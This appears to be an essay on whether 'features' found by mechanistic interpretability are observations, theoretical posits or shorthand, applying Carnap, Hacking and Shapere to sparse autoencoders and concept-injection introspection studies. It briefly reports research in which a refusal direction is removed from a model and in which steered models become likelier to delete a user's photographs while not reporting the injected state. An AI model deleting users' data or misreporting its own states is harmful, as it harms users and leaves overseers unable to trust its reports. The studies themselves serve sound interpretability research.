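# Features inside neural networks: observed, theoretical, or shorthand for behaviour

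## What researchers claim when they say a network has a feature

When researchers say that an artificial neural network has a feature, they claim that the network computes a variable internally and uses it to produce its output. A typical claim is that a network's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was active while it processed a certain sentence. Such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations rather than by its inputs and outputs alone.

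The Golden Gate Bridge is the best-known case. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a pattern inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, that was strongest on references to the bridge. Anthropic added that the pattern also appeared on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Its public announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, presented the pattern as one of millions of concepts in the model's "mind" (Anthropic's quotation marks) and reported that the model's answers began to centre on the bridge when researchers amplified the pattern.

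It isn't obvious what kind of claim researchers make when they say a network has a feature. They may have observed the feature, as one reads a temperature on a thermometer. They may have inferred something that nobody has observed, as physicists once inferred the electron. Or they may be using the word as shorthand for a long list of facts about which texts the network produces from which inputs. Philosophers of science devised tests to distinguish these kinds of claim long before anyone trained a language model. Applying those tests requires knowing what interpretability researchers measure and what they add to the measurement.

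### Activations and directions

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one, until the network produces probabilities for the next token. Each number in these lists is called an activation, and it belongs to one position inside the network, at one token, on one input. The rules for computing each list stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every text.

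Anyone who can run the network can read its activations. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can record every neuron (a single position in a layer) at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. The difficulty is saying what a neuron's activation means. In one small language model, a single neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

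For this reason, most work has moved from neurons to directions. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the layer's value along that direction. For example, if a layer's activations are (3.2, 2.4, 0.1) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the value is 3.2 × 0.8 + 2.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.0. Researchers can also raise this value by adding a positive multiple of the direction to the activations.

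### Why researchers look for directions

One of the two hypotheses that motivate the search for features is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) break it into two core claims. The first is that when several concepts are present at once, their vectors add. The second is that the length of a concept's vector corresponds to the concept's intensity. In the classic example, which dates from 2013 and is repeated in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

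The weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are represented linearly, is supported by a good deal of evidence. The strong version, that all concepts are, looks false for at least some models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) cites language models that arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles and use those circles to do calendar arithmetic. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so a single direction can't represent it.

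The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons by proposing that a network stores more features than it has neurons, giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. For example, five features can share two activations if their directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a flat plane. When only feature A is on, at strength 1, the value along its own direction is 1, along its two neighbours 0.31, and along the other two −0.81. If the next step subtracts 0.31 from each value and sets negative results to zero, only A stays above zero, at 0.69. This method fails when A and C are both on at strength 1, where C is two places round from A. Their values partly cancel, and both are zero after the next step, while B, which lies between them and is off, comes out at 0.31.

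Superposition therefore causes little interference as long as features seldom occur together. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy network that compresses five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The network can represent more features as they become rarer. Whether large language models work this way is less certain. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice.

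### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds many features in superposition, reading neurons one at a time will not find them. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Call the activations at one token a. The autoencoder first computes a list of values z:

z = ReLU(Wa + b)

Here W holds one row of weights for each entry in the dictionary, b holds one adjustable offset per entry, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry is a latent, and z₁, z₂ and so on are the latents' values at that token. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations from the dictionary directions d₁, d₂, … and a constant vector c:

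â = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise, on average over many tokens, the loss

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds a penalty for every active latent in proportion to its strength. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty, so that the solution with the lowest total uses few latents at a time. Templeton and colleagues used this form.

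This example uses the three activations (3.2, 2.4, 0.1) again, with a dictionary of four directions: d₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), d₂ = (0, 0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, −0.8, 0) and d₄ = (0, −0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the rows of W equal the dictionary directions, c is zero, and every offset in b is −0.5. The weighted sums are 4.0, 0.1, 0 and −1.36. After the offset and the ReLU, z = (3.5, 0, 0, 0). One latent is active, and the reconstruction is 3.5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (2.8, 2.1, 0). The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.35, for a loss of 0.61. An offset of zero would lower the loss on this token to 0.41, but it would also activate a second latent at 0.1 to account for what may be noise.

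Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 33,554,432 latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also notes that a network does not have a unique dictionary.

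Templeton and colleagues call the autoencoder's units "features". Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latents" because "feature" already stands for several ideas. The narrower word is worth keeping because a latent belongs to the autoencoder, and the original network may or may not compute anything that matches it.

### Labels, probes and interventions

The loss does not refer to meaning. A person or another language model adds a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" afterwards, by looking at the texts on which a latent is most active and writing down what they share. When a model does this, which is called automatic labelling, researchers then check how well the label fits other texts. For the bridge latent, Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations against a rubric. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker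 ones included references to similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments.

A reader's response, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that naming a latent after its strongest examples creates a false sense of security, since most of the time when this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The objection is compatible with the ratings, because weak activations can far outnumber strong ones. The label's accuracy therefore depends on an activation threshold that isn't included in the label. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a label that predicts when a latent will be active provides no information yet about the latent's causal role.

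To build a probe, a researcher first picks a concept, then collects inputs labelled by whether the concept applies and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues describe a case where the network apparently hardly used it. Probes on the language model BERT could predict parts of speech with over 97% accuracy, yet when researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT's performance at language modelling barely changed.

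To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting a latent's value to zero, and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations, which is how they made the Golden Gate Bridge dominate Claude's answers. In an interchange intervention, they replace part of the activations on one input with the corresponding part from another. For example, a network might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". If a researcher copies in one direction's value from a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge and the completion changes to "San Francisco", that is some evidence that the direction carries the landmark's identity. Researchers disagree about how far such results show that a feature is real.

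### What the word "feature" refers to

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for several kinds of object. Joshi and colleagues list individual neurons, linear directions, the dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder (in their view the dominant use now) and the nodes of circuits (small subnetworks that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour). Some definitions are also stricter than others, and a claim to have found a feature can fail more easily under a stricter one.

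Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a layer's representation, and treat its interpretability as a separate empirical matter. By that definition every direction is a feature, so every network trivially has some. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require much more. For them, a feature is a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it, so an experiment can refute the claim that a network has a particular feature. Bereska and Gavves offer two definitions. In the first, features are the units of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. In the second, they are whatever the network would ideally assign to single neurons if it had enough neurons. Because the second definition describes a larger network that does not exist, no measurement on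 the actual network could show a feature directly. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition, though they add that confused concepts can still be useful in practice.

Sometimes "feature" refers to something in the input rather than inside the network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and uses separate terms for the vector that encodes the pattern and the number that measures how strongly it is present. Many authors are less careful. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher on the forum LessWrong collected passages from two founding papers of the field that switch between these senses. One of the papers, from 2020, describes features as "connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but elsewhere describes neurons that recognise "dog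 related features", which places them in the picture.

Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, from its content, the thing or property it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this distinction to interpretability researchers because it separates the question of which contents a network represents (the bridge, or only words that tend to occur near its name?) from the question of which neurons or directions serve as vehicles. They also observe that explaining behaviour by features is a form of representational explanation. Researchers who explain behaviour this way go beyond reporting activations, because they claim that an internal item has the function of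 carrying information about something outside the network.

### Three sentences to test

Much of the confusion comes from moving too quickly between statements like the following. The numbers in them are imaginary.

1. "This activation is 3.2 at token 7."
2. "Latent 4,217 is active at token 7."
3. "The network represents the Golden Gate Bridge at token 7."

The activation sentence gives a number the network computed. A researcher could get it wrong through a software bug or by reading the wrong position, but can check it just by running the same network on the same text again.

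Checking the latent sentence also requires running the network, as well as the weights of an autoencoder that researchers trained for the purpose. Given those weights, the sentence is equivalent to an inequality about activations. In the small example above, "latent 1 is active" means exactly that 0.8 times the first activation plus 0.6 times the second exceeds 0.5. The inequality doesn't show why this combination of activations matters more than any other, and a different training run might produce a dictionary in which no latent tracks that combination.

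The bridge sentence goes further because it is a claim about what the network represents. It can be false while the latent sentence is true, for instance if token 7 belongs to a passage about another monument on which the latent is weakly active. It can also be true while the latent is off. Barez and colleagues caution that a structure researchers find and manipulate may be only one of many that a network has for the same concept. In their example, a direction that steers a model towards declining requests may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

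A sentence saying that a network has a feature could make one of three kinds of claim. It may report something observed. It may be theoretical, positing something beyond what anyone has observed, in which case its standing depends on the theory around it. Or it may be a convenient summary that one could replace with a longer statement about inputs and outputs, or about raw activations, without losing any prediction. Joshi and colleagues raise a version of this question when they ask whether researchers who describe a "deception feature" in a language model have discovered something the model actually represents or constructed a useful fiction for predicting and steering it. They think much of the literature implies that researchers have discovered such a representation but shows only that the description is useful.

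An answer that holds for one of the sentences may not hold for the others. One could consistently say that the activation sentence reports an observation, the latent sentence is shorthand for an inequality between activations, and the bridge sentence is a hypothesis. The fact that every activation can be inspected supports the activation sentence, but it doesn't show that the bridge feature is real.

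## Carnap's test for an observable predicate

Whether any of the three sentences about token 7 reports an observation depends on what makes something observable. In *Testability and Meaning*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1936) gave an explicit test for whether a predicate is observable. A predicate is a word or phrase that people apply to things, such as "red" or "has a temperature of 100 °C".

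Carnap needed observable predicates because he had given up the idea that experience can conclusively prove a sentence. Even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies an unlimited number of predictions about what further looking and chemical analysis would show, so people can only confirm it to a higher and higher degree. They often confirm one predicate through others, as when they infer a temperature from the height of a mercury column, but this process has to end at predicates they can confirm directly.

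### The observer and the decision

Carnap calls a predicate P observable for an observer N if, for suitable things b and under suitable circumstances, N can decide after only a few observations whether b is P. N decides by confirming either "b is P" or "b is not P" strongly enough to accept or reject "b is P". On a natural reading, N must be able to decide both ways, so someone who recognises a few red things but can't rule out red for anything else doesn't meet the condition.

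"Red" is observable for a person with normal colour vision, who only has to look at a nearby spot in sufficient light, but not for a colour-blind person. "An electric field of such and such an amount" isn't observable for anyone. People know how to test for a field, but they need instruments, and they must first make many observations to check that the objects in front of them are the right kind of instrument.

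Carnap admitted that this test is vague, because people can decide some sentences more quickly than others and the differences are continuous. For simplicity, he still drew a sharp line between observable and non-observable predicates, and he called its position arbitrary. He thought this did little harm, because the line's position hardly affects which sentences people can confirm or test.

The reference to N matters because people differ in what they can observe. In the second half of *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1937) imagined a person who wants to build a scientific language on colour words and share it with others. This person must find out whether the others, with or without training, can use the words in sufficient agreement with him. If a completely colour-blind man wants to join, they can switch to degrees of brightness, and if a blind man does, they can build the same physical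 language on the single predicate "solid". In the first half of the essay, Carnap argued that even someone completely blind and deaf could determine every physical property by touch, given instruments with palpable pointers. By this argument, the lack of a sense for activations does not prevent us from confirming sentences about them.

### Testable and confirmable predicates

Carnap's second basic term is "realizable". A predicate is realizable by N if N can make it true of something. People can realize "has a temperature of 100 °C" because they know how to heat things, but in 1936 nobody could realize "is a substance with a refractive index of 10". Steering is a way of realizing a predicate inside a network.

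With both terms in hand, Carnap could explain how people test for something they can't observe. They adopt a test sentence of this form:

If Q₁, then: Q₃ if and only if Q₂.

Q₁ describes the test, Q₂ the result and Q₃ the property being tested for. In Carnap's example, Q₁ is that someone puts a mercury thermometer into a liquid and stirs until the mercury stops moving. Q₂ is that the top of the mercury column stands at the mark 100, and Q₃ is that the liquid has a temperature of 100 °C. Q₁ must be realizable, so that someone can carry out the test, and people must already know how to decide whether Q₂ holds.

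A predicate is testable if it is observable or if such test sentences connect it, in one or more steps, to observable predicates. It is confirmable if sentences of the same form connect it to observable predicates, even if nobody knows how to bring about Q₁. Every observable predicate is therefore testable, and every testable predicate is confirmable, but neither holds in reverse.

Carnap illustrated the gap between confirmable and testable predicates with a disease that doctors can recognise but can't produce. Only some patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors may want a word for people who would develop it if they caught the disease. The word is useful and confirmable, but doctors can't test a healthy person for the property. They have to wait until the person happens to fall ill. If they later discover that all such people share a chemical property of the blood, the word becomes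 testable.

A test sentence is weaker than a definition because it leaves open what temperature a liquid has when nobody has put a thermometer into it. Carnap counted a single test sentence of this form as analytic, meaning that it makes no claim about facts and only helps fix how people use the new word. Adding a second test sentence for the same word can introduce a factual claim. If one sentence ties "100 °C" to a mercury thermometer and another ties it to an electrical one, together they imply that the two instruments agree whenever someone uses both on the same liquid, which could be false.

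In a 1966 book, Carnap separated two senses of "observable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains that philosophers use the word for what people perceive directly, without instruments or inference, such as "blue", "hard" and "colder than". Physicists also use it for quantities they can measure in a relatively simple and direct way, such as temperature, pressure and electric current. Carnap thought neither side was misusing the word.

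### Applying the test to token 7

Carnap wrote about red spots and thermometers, and the verdicts that follow apply his definitions to a case he never considered.

Suppose first that N is a researcher who has the network's weights and a computer. To check the sentence "This activation is 3.2 at token 7", N reads a numeral on a screen. In the philosopher's sense, N observes only that the screen shows 3.2. The activation, like the electric field, is not observable in this sense, because N must first make sure that the program reads the right layer and position. In the physicist's sense, the activation is about as observable as a temperature. It is testable in either sense. Q₁ is that someone runs the network on the text and reads out that position, which N can do at will.

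Now suppose that N uses the same network through a chat window and has no access to its weights. N can describe the observations that would confirm the activation sentence but can't make them, so for N the sentence is confirmable but not testable. Almost everyone outside Anthropic is in this position with Claude.

The sentence "Latent 4,217 is active at token 7" also involves an autoencoder. A test sentence for it might use these parts:

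- Q₁: someone runs the autoencoder's encoder on the activations at token 7.
- Q₂: the output for latent 4,217 exceeds zero.
- Q₃: feature 4,217 is present at token 7.

The researcher can bring about Q₁ and read off Q₂, so the predicate in Q₃ is testable. But Q₃ is about a feature, while the original sentence was about a latent. If Q₃ were only "latent 4,217 is active", researchers wouldn't need a test sentence, because an inequality between activations already defines when the latent is active, whether or not anyone runs the encoder. A feature, however, is supposed to belong to the network itself.

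With only this one test sentence, nobody could be wrong to replace "latent" with "feature", because the sentence stipulates the connection, even though the replacement looks like a big step. Someone could pick a direction and a threshold at random and define "Random feature 12 is present" in the same way, and it would be just as testable. Testability guarantees that researchers can agree on when to apply a word, but it doesn't show that the word refers to anything the network uses.

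A second test introduces the factual risk. Suppose researchers also train a probe for the feature and adopt another test sentence, under which the feature is present if and only if the probe's output exceeds some threshold. Together, the two test sentences imply that the latent and the probe agree on every token where someone runs both. If the two disagree on any token, researchers have to drop one of the tests or admit that they were using one word for two things.

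In the sentence "The network represents the Golden Gate Bridge at token 7", the predicate "represents the bridge" applies to the network. The sentence can seem easier to check by observation than the other two because anyone who reads English can see whether a passage mentions the bridge, but "mentions the bridge" applies to the passage. Carnap made the same kind of distinction for perception, between "round and red", which applies to a spot on the table, and "having a visual perception of something round and red", which applies to the person looking at it.

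Researchers can't observe that a network represents the bridge, even in the physicist's sense, because there is no simple, agreed way to measure it. They can adopt a test sentence, but they have to choose whether it uses a latent, a probe or an intervention. If it uses the bridge latent, a threshold of zero is too low, because Templeton and colleagues found weak activations on other monuments. A higher threshold could exclude passages where the network represents the bridge weakly. Settling these questions makes the claim testable, but it also settles much of what researchers were arguing about.

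| Observer N | "This activation is 3.2" | "Latent 4,217 is active" | "The network represents the bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| User without the weights | Confirmable, not testable | Confirmable, not testable | Confirmable at most |
| Researcher, philosopher's sense | Testable, not observable | Testable, not observable | Testable once N chooses a test sentence |
| Researcher, physicist's sense | Observable | Observable if the encoder's arithmetic counts as simple measurement | Testable once N chooses a test sentence |

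Some claims about features resemble the disease example even for researchers who have the weights. Most latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were never active in the text they sampled. Someone might claim that such a latent would respond to a particular subject, but if nobody knows how to write a text that activates it, researchers can only wait for one to turn up. A method for constructing such texts would make this claim testable, as the blood test did for the disease.

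### Two objections to the distinction

In 1962 the philosopher Grover Maxwell argued against the idea that people can't observe things through instruments. If that were true, people wouldn't observe what they see through their glasses, which is hard to believe. If glasses are acceptable, a slightly stronger lens should be too, and so on up to a microscope. It is hard to say where in this series observation ends and inference begins.

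Carnap's defenders can accept nearly all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he had made observability relative to an observer, and that in 1966 he described a continuum from direct sensory observation to enormously complex, indirect methods. "Obviously no sharp line can be drawn across this continuum", he wrote. The distinction doesn't have to match everyday usage, as long as it helps to analyse scientific theories.

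The reply preserves the distinction but makes it less useful for arguments about what exists. A network contains a similar continuum. N can read one activation, add up two of them with weights, or add up thousands and set negative results to zero. Nothing in the arithmetic marks where measurement ends. If people choose where to draw the line, researchers can make "we observe features" true or false by moving it, without learning anything about the network.

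Hilary Putnam objected in "What Theories Are Not" (1962) that some words apply to both observable and unobservable things. Newton's theory of light used colour words for particles far too small to see, and spatial terms apply to visible and invisible things alike. If "red" is an observation term, it is odd that it can describe something unobservable. The Carnapian reply is to split the word into "red₁", an observable predicate that applies to visible objects, and "red₂", a non-observable one that applies to the particles. Putnam also complained that defining theoretical terms as those that aren't observational leaves out their connection to any theory, a gap that Joseph Sneed's later criterion addresses.

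Feature labels can be split in the same way as "red". "Golden Gate Bridge₁" applies to passages that mention the bridge, which any reader can check, and "Golden Gate Bridge₂" applies to a state of the network. Using the same words for both makes the internal state sound as familiar as the bridge. Once the two labels are separated, the connection between them is an empirical generalisation, for example that a passage usually mentions the bridge when the network is in the Golden Gate Bridge₂ state. If the latent's activity marks that state, Templeton and colleagues' ratings support this generalisation at high activations and count against it at low ones. The ratings cover only passages on which the latent was active, so they don't show whether the converse holds, that the network is usually in that state when a passage mentions the bridge.

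### Whether the network can be the observer

So far N has been a person, but Carnap's definition covers any organism. He also counted some predicates as observable even though outsiders can't apply them directly. His example was "being in the state of thinking about Vienna" (Carnap 1937). A person in that state can normally be aware of it and directly confirm the sentence about himself. Carnap also discussed "This stone is now thinking about Vienna", which the Vienna Circle used to dismiss as meaningless and which he now preferred to call false.

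Unlike a stone, a language model produces sentences about its own states, though it isn't an organism. Carnap left the exact definition of "observable" to a behaviouristic theory of language. On that approach, what matters is whether the model accepts and rejects the right sentences, which we can ask without deciding whether it is conscious.

Testing whether a model can report its internal states requires a state that the model can't infer from its input. If the input is a text about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the model could use the text to answer whether it represents the bridge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created suitable states in Anthropic's Claude models by concept injection, which combines steering with a question about it. To get a direction for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations just before the model's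 reply to the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average over other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the direction to its activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently answered yes and named the right concept. It also had to report the detection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same directions didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose right answer was no, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result.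 In one failure, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

These figures fit only half of Carnap's definition. Opus 4.1 could sometimes accept the sentence "I have an injected thought" for good reason, but its rejections carried little information. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection. Even if the true false-positive rate is 3%, which zero false positives in 100 trials doesn't rule out, a successful report raises the probability of an injection from 50% to about 87%. A failure to report one lowers it only to about 45%. Lindsey ran the experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

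The rate also depends on how researchers ask. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen-32B, which normally denied any injection, although signs of detection appeared in its middle layers and faded towards the last ones. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers removed a direction associated with refusals from the open model Gemma3-27B. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The version of Gemma not trained as an assistant claimed an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. A low detection rate in the output may therefore understate the information available inside the model.

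### Which predicate the network can apply

Models detect that a concept has been injected more often than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen3-235B detected injections in up to 53.9% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Its wrong answers were "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong answers should have resembled the injected concept, but they didn't.

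Lederman and Mahowald also found that the bias towards yes is sometimes too narrow for unrelated questions to reveal. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At the layers where the two answers differed, Qwen still sometimes claimed to feel as though it had hands. It claimed this less often than it reported an injected thought, which is why Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains.

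The models may only be sensitive to anything odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but injected nothing into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called these trials injections too. When offered "the text manipulated me" as a third answer, both models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of trial reliably. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so his results can't show which of the two a model reports.

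In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) deny that this shows a lack of introspection. They count noticing an internally caused anomaly as introspective if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into an answer. They kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions or nowhere, and had the model choose a position or "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, three open models found the right one in 44% to 66% of injected trials, against 10% for guessing. On trials without an injection, they chose "none" 63% to 89% of the time. The labels mattered a good deal, and with shuffled digits as labels, the Llama model chose "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection.

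Carnap's definition applies to one predicate at a time, which makes part of this dispute easier to state. "Something is unusual", "someone altered my activations" and "I am representing bread" are different predicates, and a network may be able to decide one without the others. The evidence is strongest for predicates about location. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside the open model OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one they had altered. In a setting they chose because it suited the finished model, the model was right in 89.6% of trials, compared with 11.1% for guessing. "Sentence 4 was altered" is close to observable for that network in that setting. When they made the alteration at a later layer, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

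The same study compares two candidates for N, a linear probe and the model itself, on identical trials. The probe, trained on 288 labelled examples, found the altered sentence in 99.1% of trials. The gap between the two was much wider early in the model's training, when the probe was already right in 98.3% of trials and the model's own answers were at chance. Even in a network with random weights, a probe did better than chance. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the location is easy to extract, so a model can report it without broader access to its own computation.

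A network can also fail to report a state that affects its behaviour and that researchers can easily detect. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered open models along a direction that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. Qwen2.5-32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 steered trials, although this steering made it much more likely to delete a user's photographs than steering towards sadness did. Probes separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the models began their reports. After training on 80 tasks, however, two smaller models correctly reported the injected state on all 40 held-out tasks, though the skill hardly carried over to states outside the training. Carnap allowed an observer to learn a predicate through training, so pain may have become observable for these models in his sense.

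Carnap's standard is also lenient in that it doesn't require an observer to be more reliable than anyone else. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) does require this of introspection, which it defines as a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation. For Carnap, "red" is observable for one person even though everyone nearby can see the spot just as well. He didn't require any particular mechanism either. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large, which would give reliable answers without representing anything about its own states. If only reliable acceptance and rejection matter, it is unclear why this rule, or a smoke alarm, wouldn't count as an observer. Carnap presumably assumed that N understands the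 sentence, but his explanation doesn't include a test for that.

Even if a future network could decide every sentence about its own features, researchers would still have to read its answers to learn what it had decided. Carnap made this point about human colleagues, whose results nobody can use without hearing or reading their reports. The network's answer would give researchers one more test sentence: if someone asks the network whether a feature is present (Q₁), then if it answers yes (Q₂), the feature is present (Q₃). Researchers would have to check this test against their other tests, as they would with any new instrument.

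## When reading an instrument counts as observing

To get a labelled feature, researchers record a network's activations, convert them to latents with a sparse autoencoder, and label the latents. Anyone with the network's weights can reproduce the activations exactly, but the latents depend on how the autoencoder was trained, and the labels are interpretations. Scientists claim to observe the inside of a cell and the core of the Sun through much longer chains of steps. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Dudley Shapere gave accounts of when such claims are justified, which suggest questions to ask about sparse autoencoders.

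### Microscopes and independent instruments

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking quotes a passage stating that microscopic vision can't be compared with ordinary vision, because images of minute objects depend entirely on diffraction, the spreading of light waves around small obstacles. He also recalls the philosopher Gustav Bergmann, who held that he saw only a patch of colour through a microscope and that microscopic objects weren't literally physical things.

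Hacking first argued in a 1981 article that biologists have good reason to believe what microscopes show them. In one of his examples, an electron microscope shows small dark spots in blood platelets. The spots could be artefacts of the instrument or of the way the sample was prepared. To find out, biologists put the platelets on a fine grid with labelled squares and look at the same squares through a fluorescence microscope. The spots appear again in the same arrangement. The two microscopes rely on very different physical processes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

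The grid provides a second argument. People draw it at a visible size, shrink it photographically and deposit metal along its lines. Through the microscope they see the labelled squares they drew, which is hard to explain unless the microscope shows roughly what is there. Biologists also interfere with their specimens, for example by injecting fluid into one part of a cell and watching that part change.

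Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence when they share a step. In the 1950s and 1960s, electron microscopists repeatedly saw small pouches in the membranes of bacteria and named them mesosomes. Most biologists now think the chemicals used to preserve the cells produced the pouches. More pictures of cells prepared in the same way could not have exposed the mistake.

### Background theory and insensitive instruments

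Shapere's 1982 article "The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy" starts from astrophysicists' claim that they could observe the Sun's core directly. Light from the core scatters for thousands of years before it escapes, so sunlight carries information mostly about the surface. Neutrinos are particles that hardly interact with matter, so they leave the core almost undisturbed. In a South Dakota mine, physicists detected a few of them using a tank of about 400,000 litres of cleaning fluid, in which a neutrino occasionally turned a chlorine atom into a radioactive argon atom.

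On Shapere's definition, we directly observe something when an appropriate receptor receives information that has travelled from it without interference. To decide whether this has happened, we need theories of the source (nuclear reactions in the Sun), the transmission (how neutrinos travel) and the receptor (how chlorine responds to them). The receptor doesn't have to be a human sense organ. *Experience generalized* defends a similar view, that experience always got its authority from an unbroken physical connection to the thing, not from the sense organs. It criticises Hacking for asking whether we see through a microscope at all.

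Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when what the observer reports depends on theory. This dependence needn't be a defect, because the observation can still contradict what the observer expected. In the neutrino experiment, physicists relied on theory at every step, yet the tank registered only about a third of the neutrinos they had predicted. They eventually explained the shortfall by neutrinos changing type on the way to Earth.

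An instrument that gives the same reading whatever is there has a much worse problem. Someone who reads 20 °C off a thermometer that has been stuck at 20 °C for years hasn't observed the temperature, even if it happens to be 20 °C. One can express the difference as a ratio:

P(reading, if the feature is present) / P(reading, if the feature is absent)

When this ratio is 1, the reading gives no reason to change one's mind. Researchers may need a good deal of theory to estimate the ratio, which makes the observation theory-laden, but the observation is still informative if the ratio is well above or below 1.

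### What an autoencoder would need

Neither philosopher applied his account to neural networks, so the following requirements are an extrapolation. Hacking's arguments suggest that researchers should be able to do three things:

- build activations out of directions they chose themselves, as people build the grid, and get those directions back from the autoencoder
- find the same variable on the same tokens with a method that works differently, since two autoencoders trained in the same way could share an artefact even where they agree
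- change the variable, for instance by editing the bridge out of the text, and see the latent's value change accordingly

On Shapere's account, observation requires well-supported theories of the source, the transmission and the receptor. Copying activations into the encoder adds no noise, so that part of the transmission is unusually good. But if the superposition hypothesis is right, many features add to the same activations, and the encoder has to separate them. The theory of the source would have to come from the superposition and linear representation hypotheses, which are in dispute. A theory of the receptor would predict what the encoder does when the feature is absent. Nobody has a full theory of that, but researchers can try to find out by experiment.

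### Activations with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran what amounts to a grid test. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated these as the true features. Each artificial set of activations was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these sums, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data. Nobody knows the matching values for a real network.

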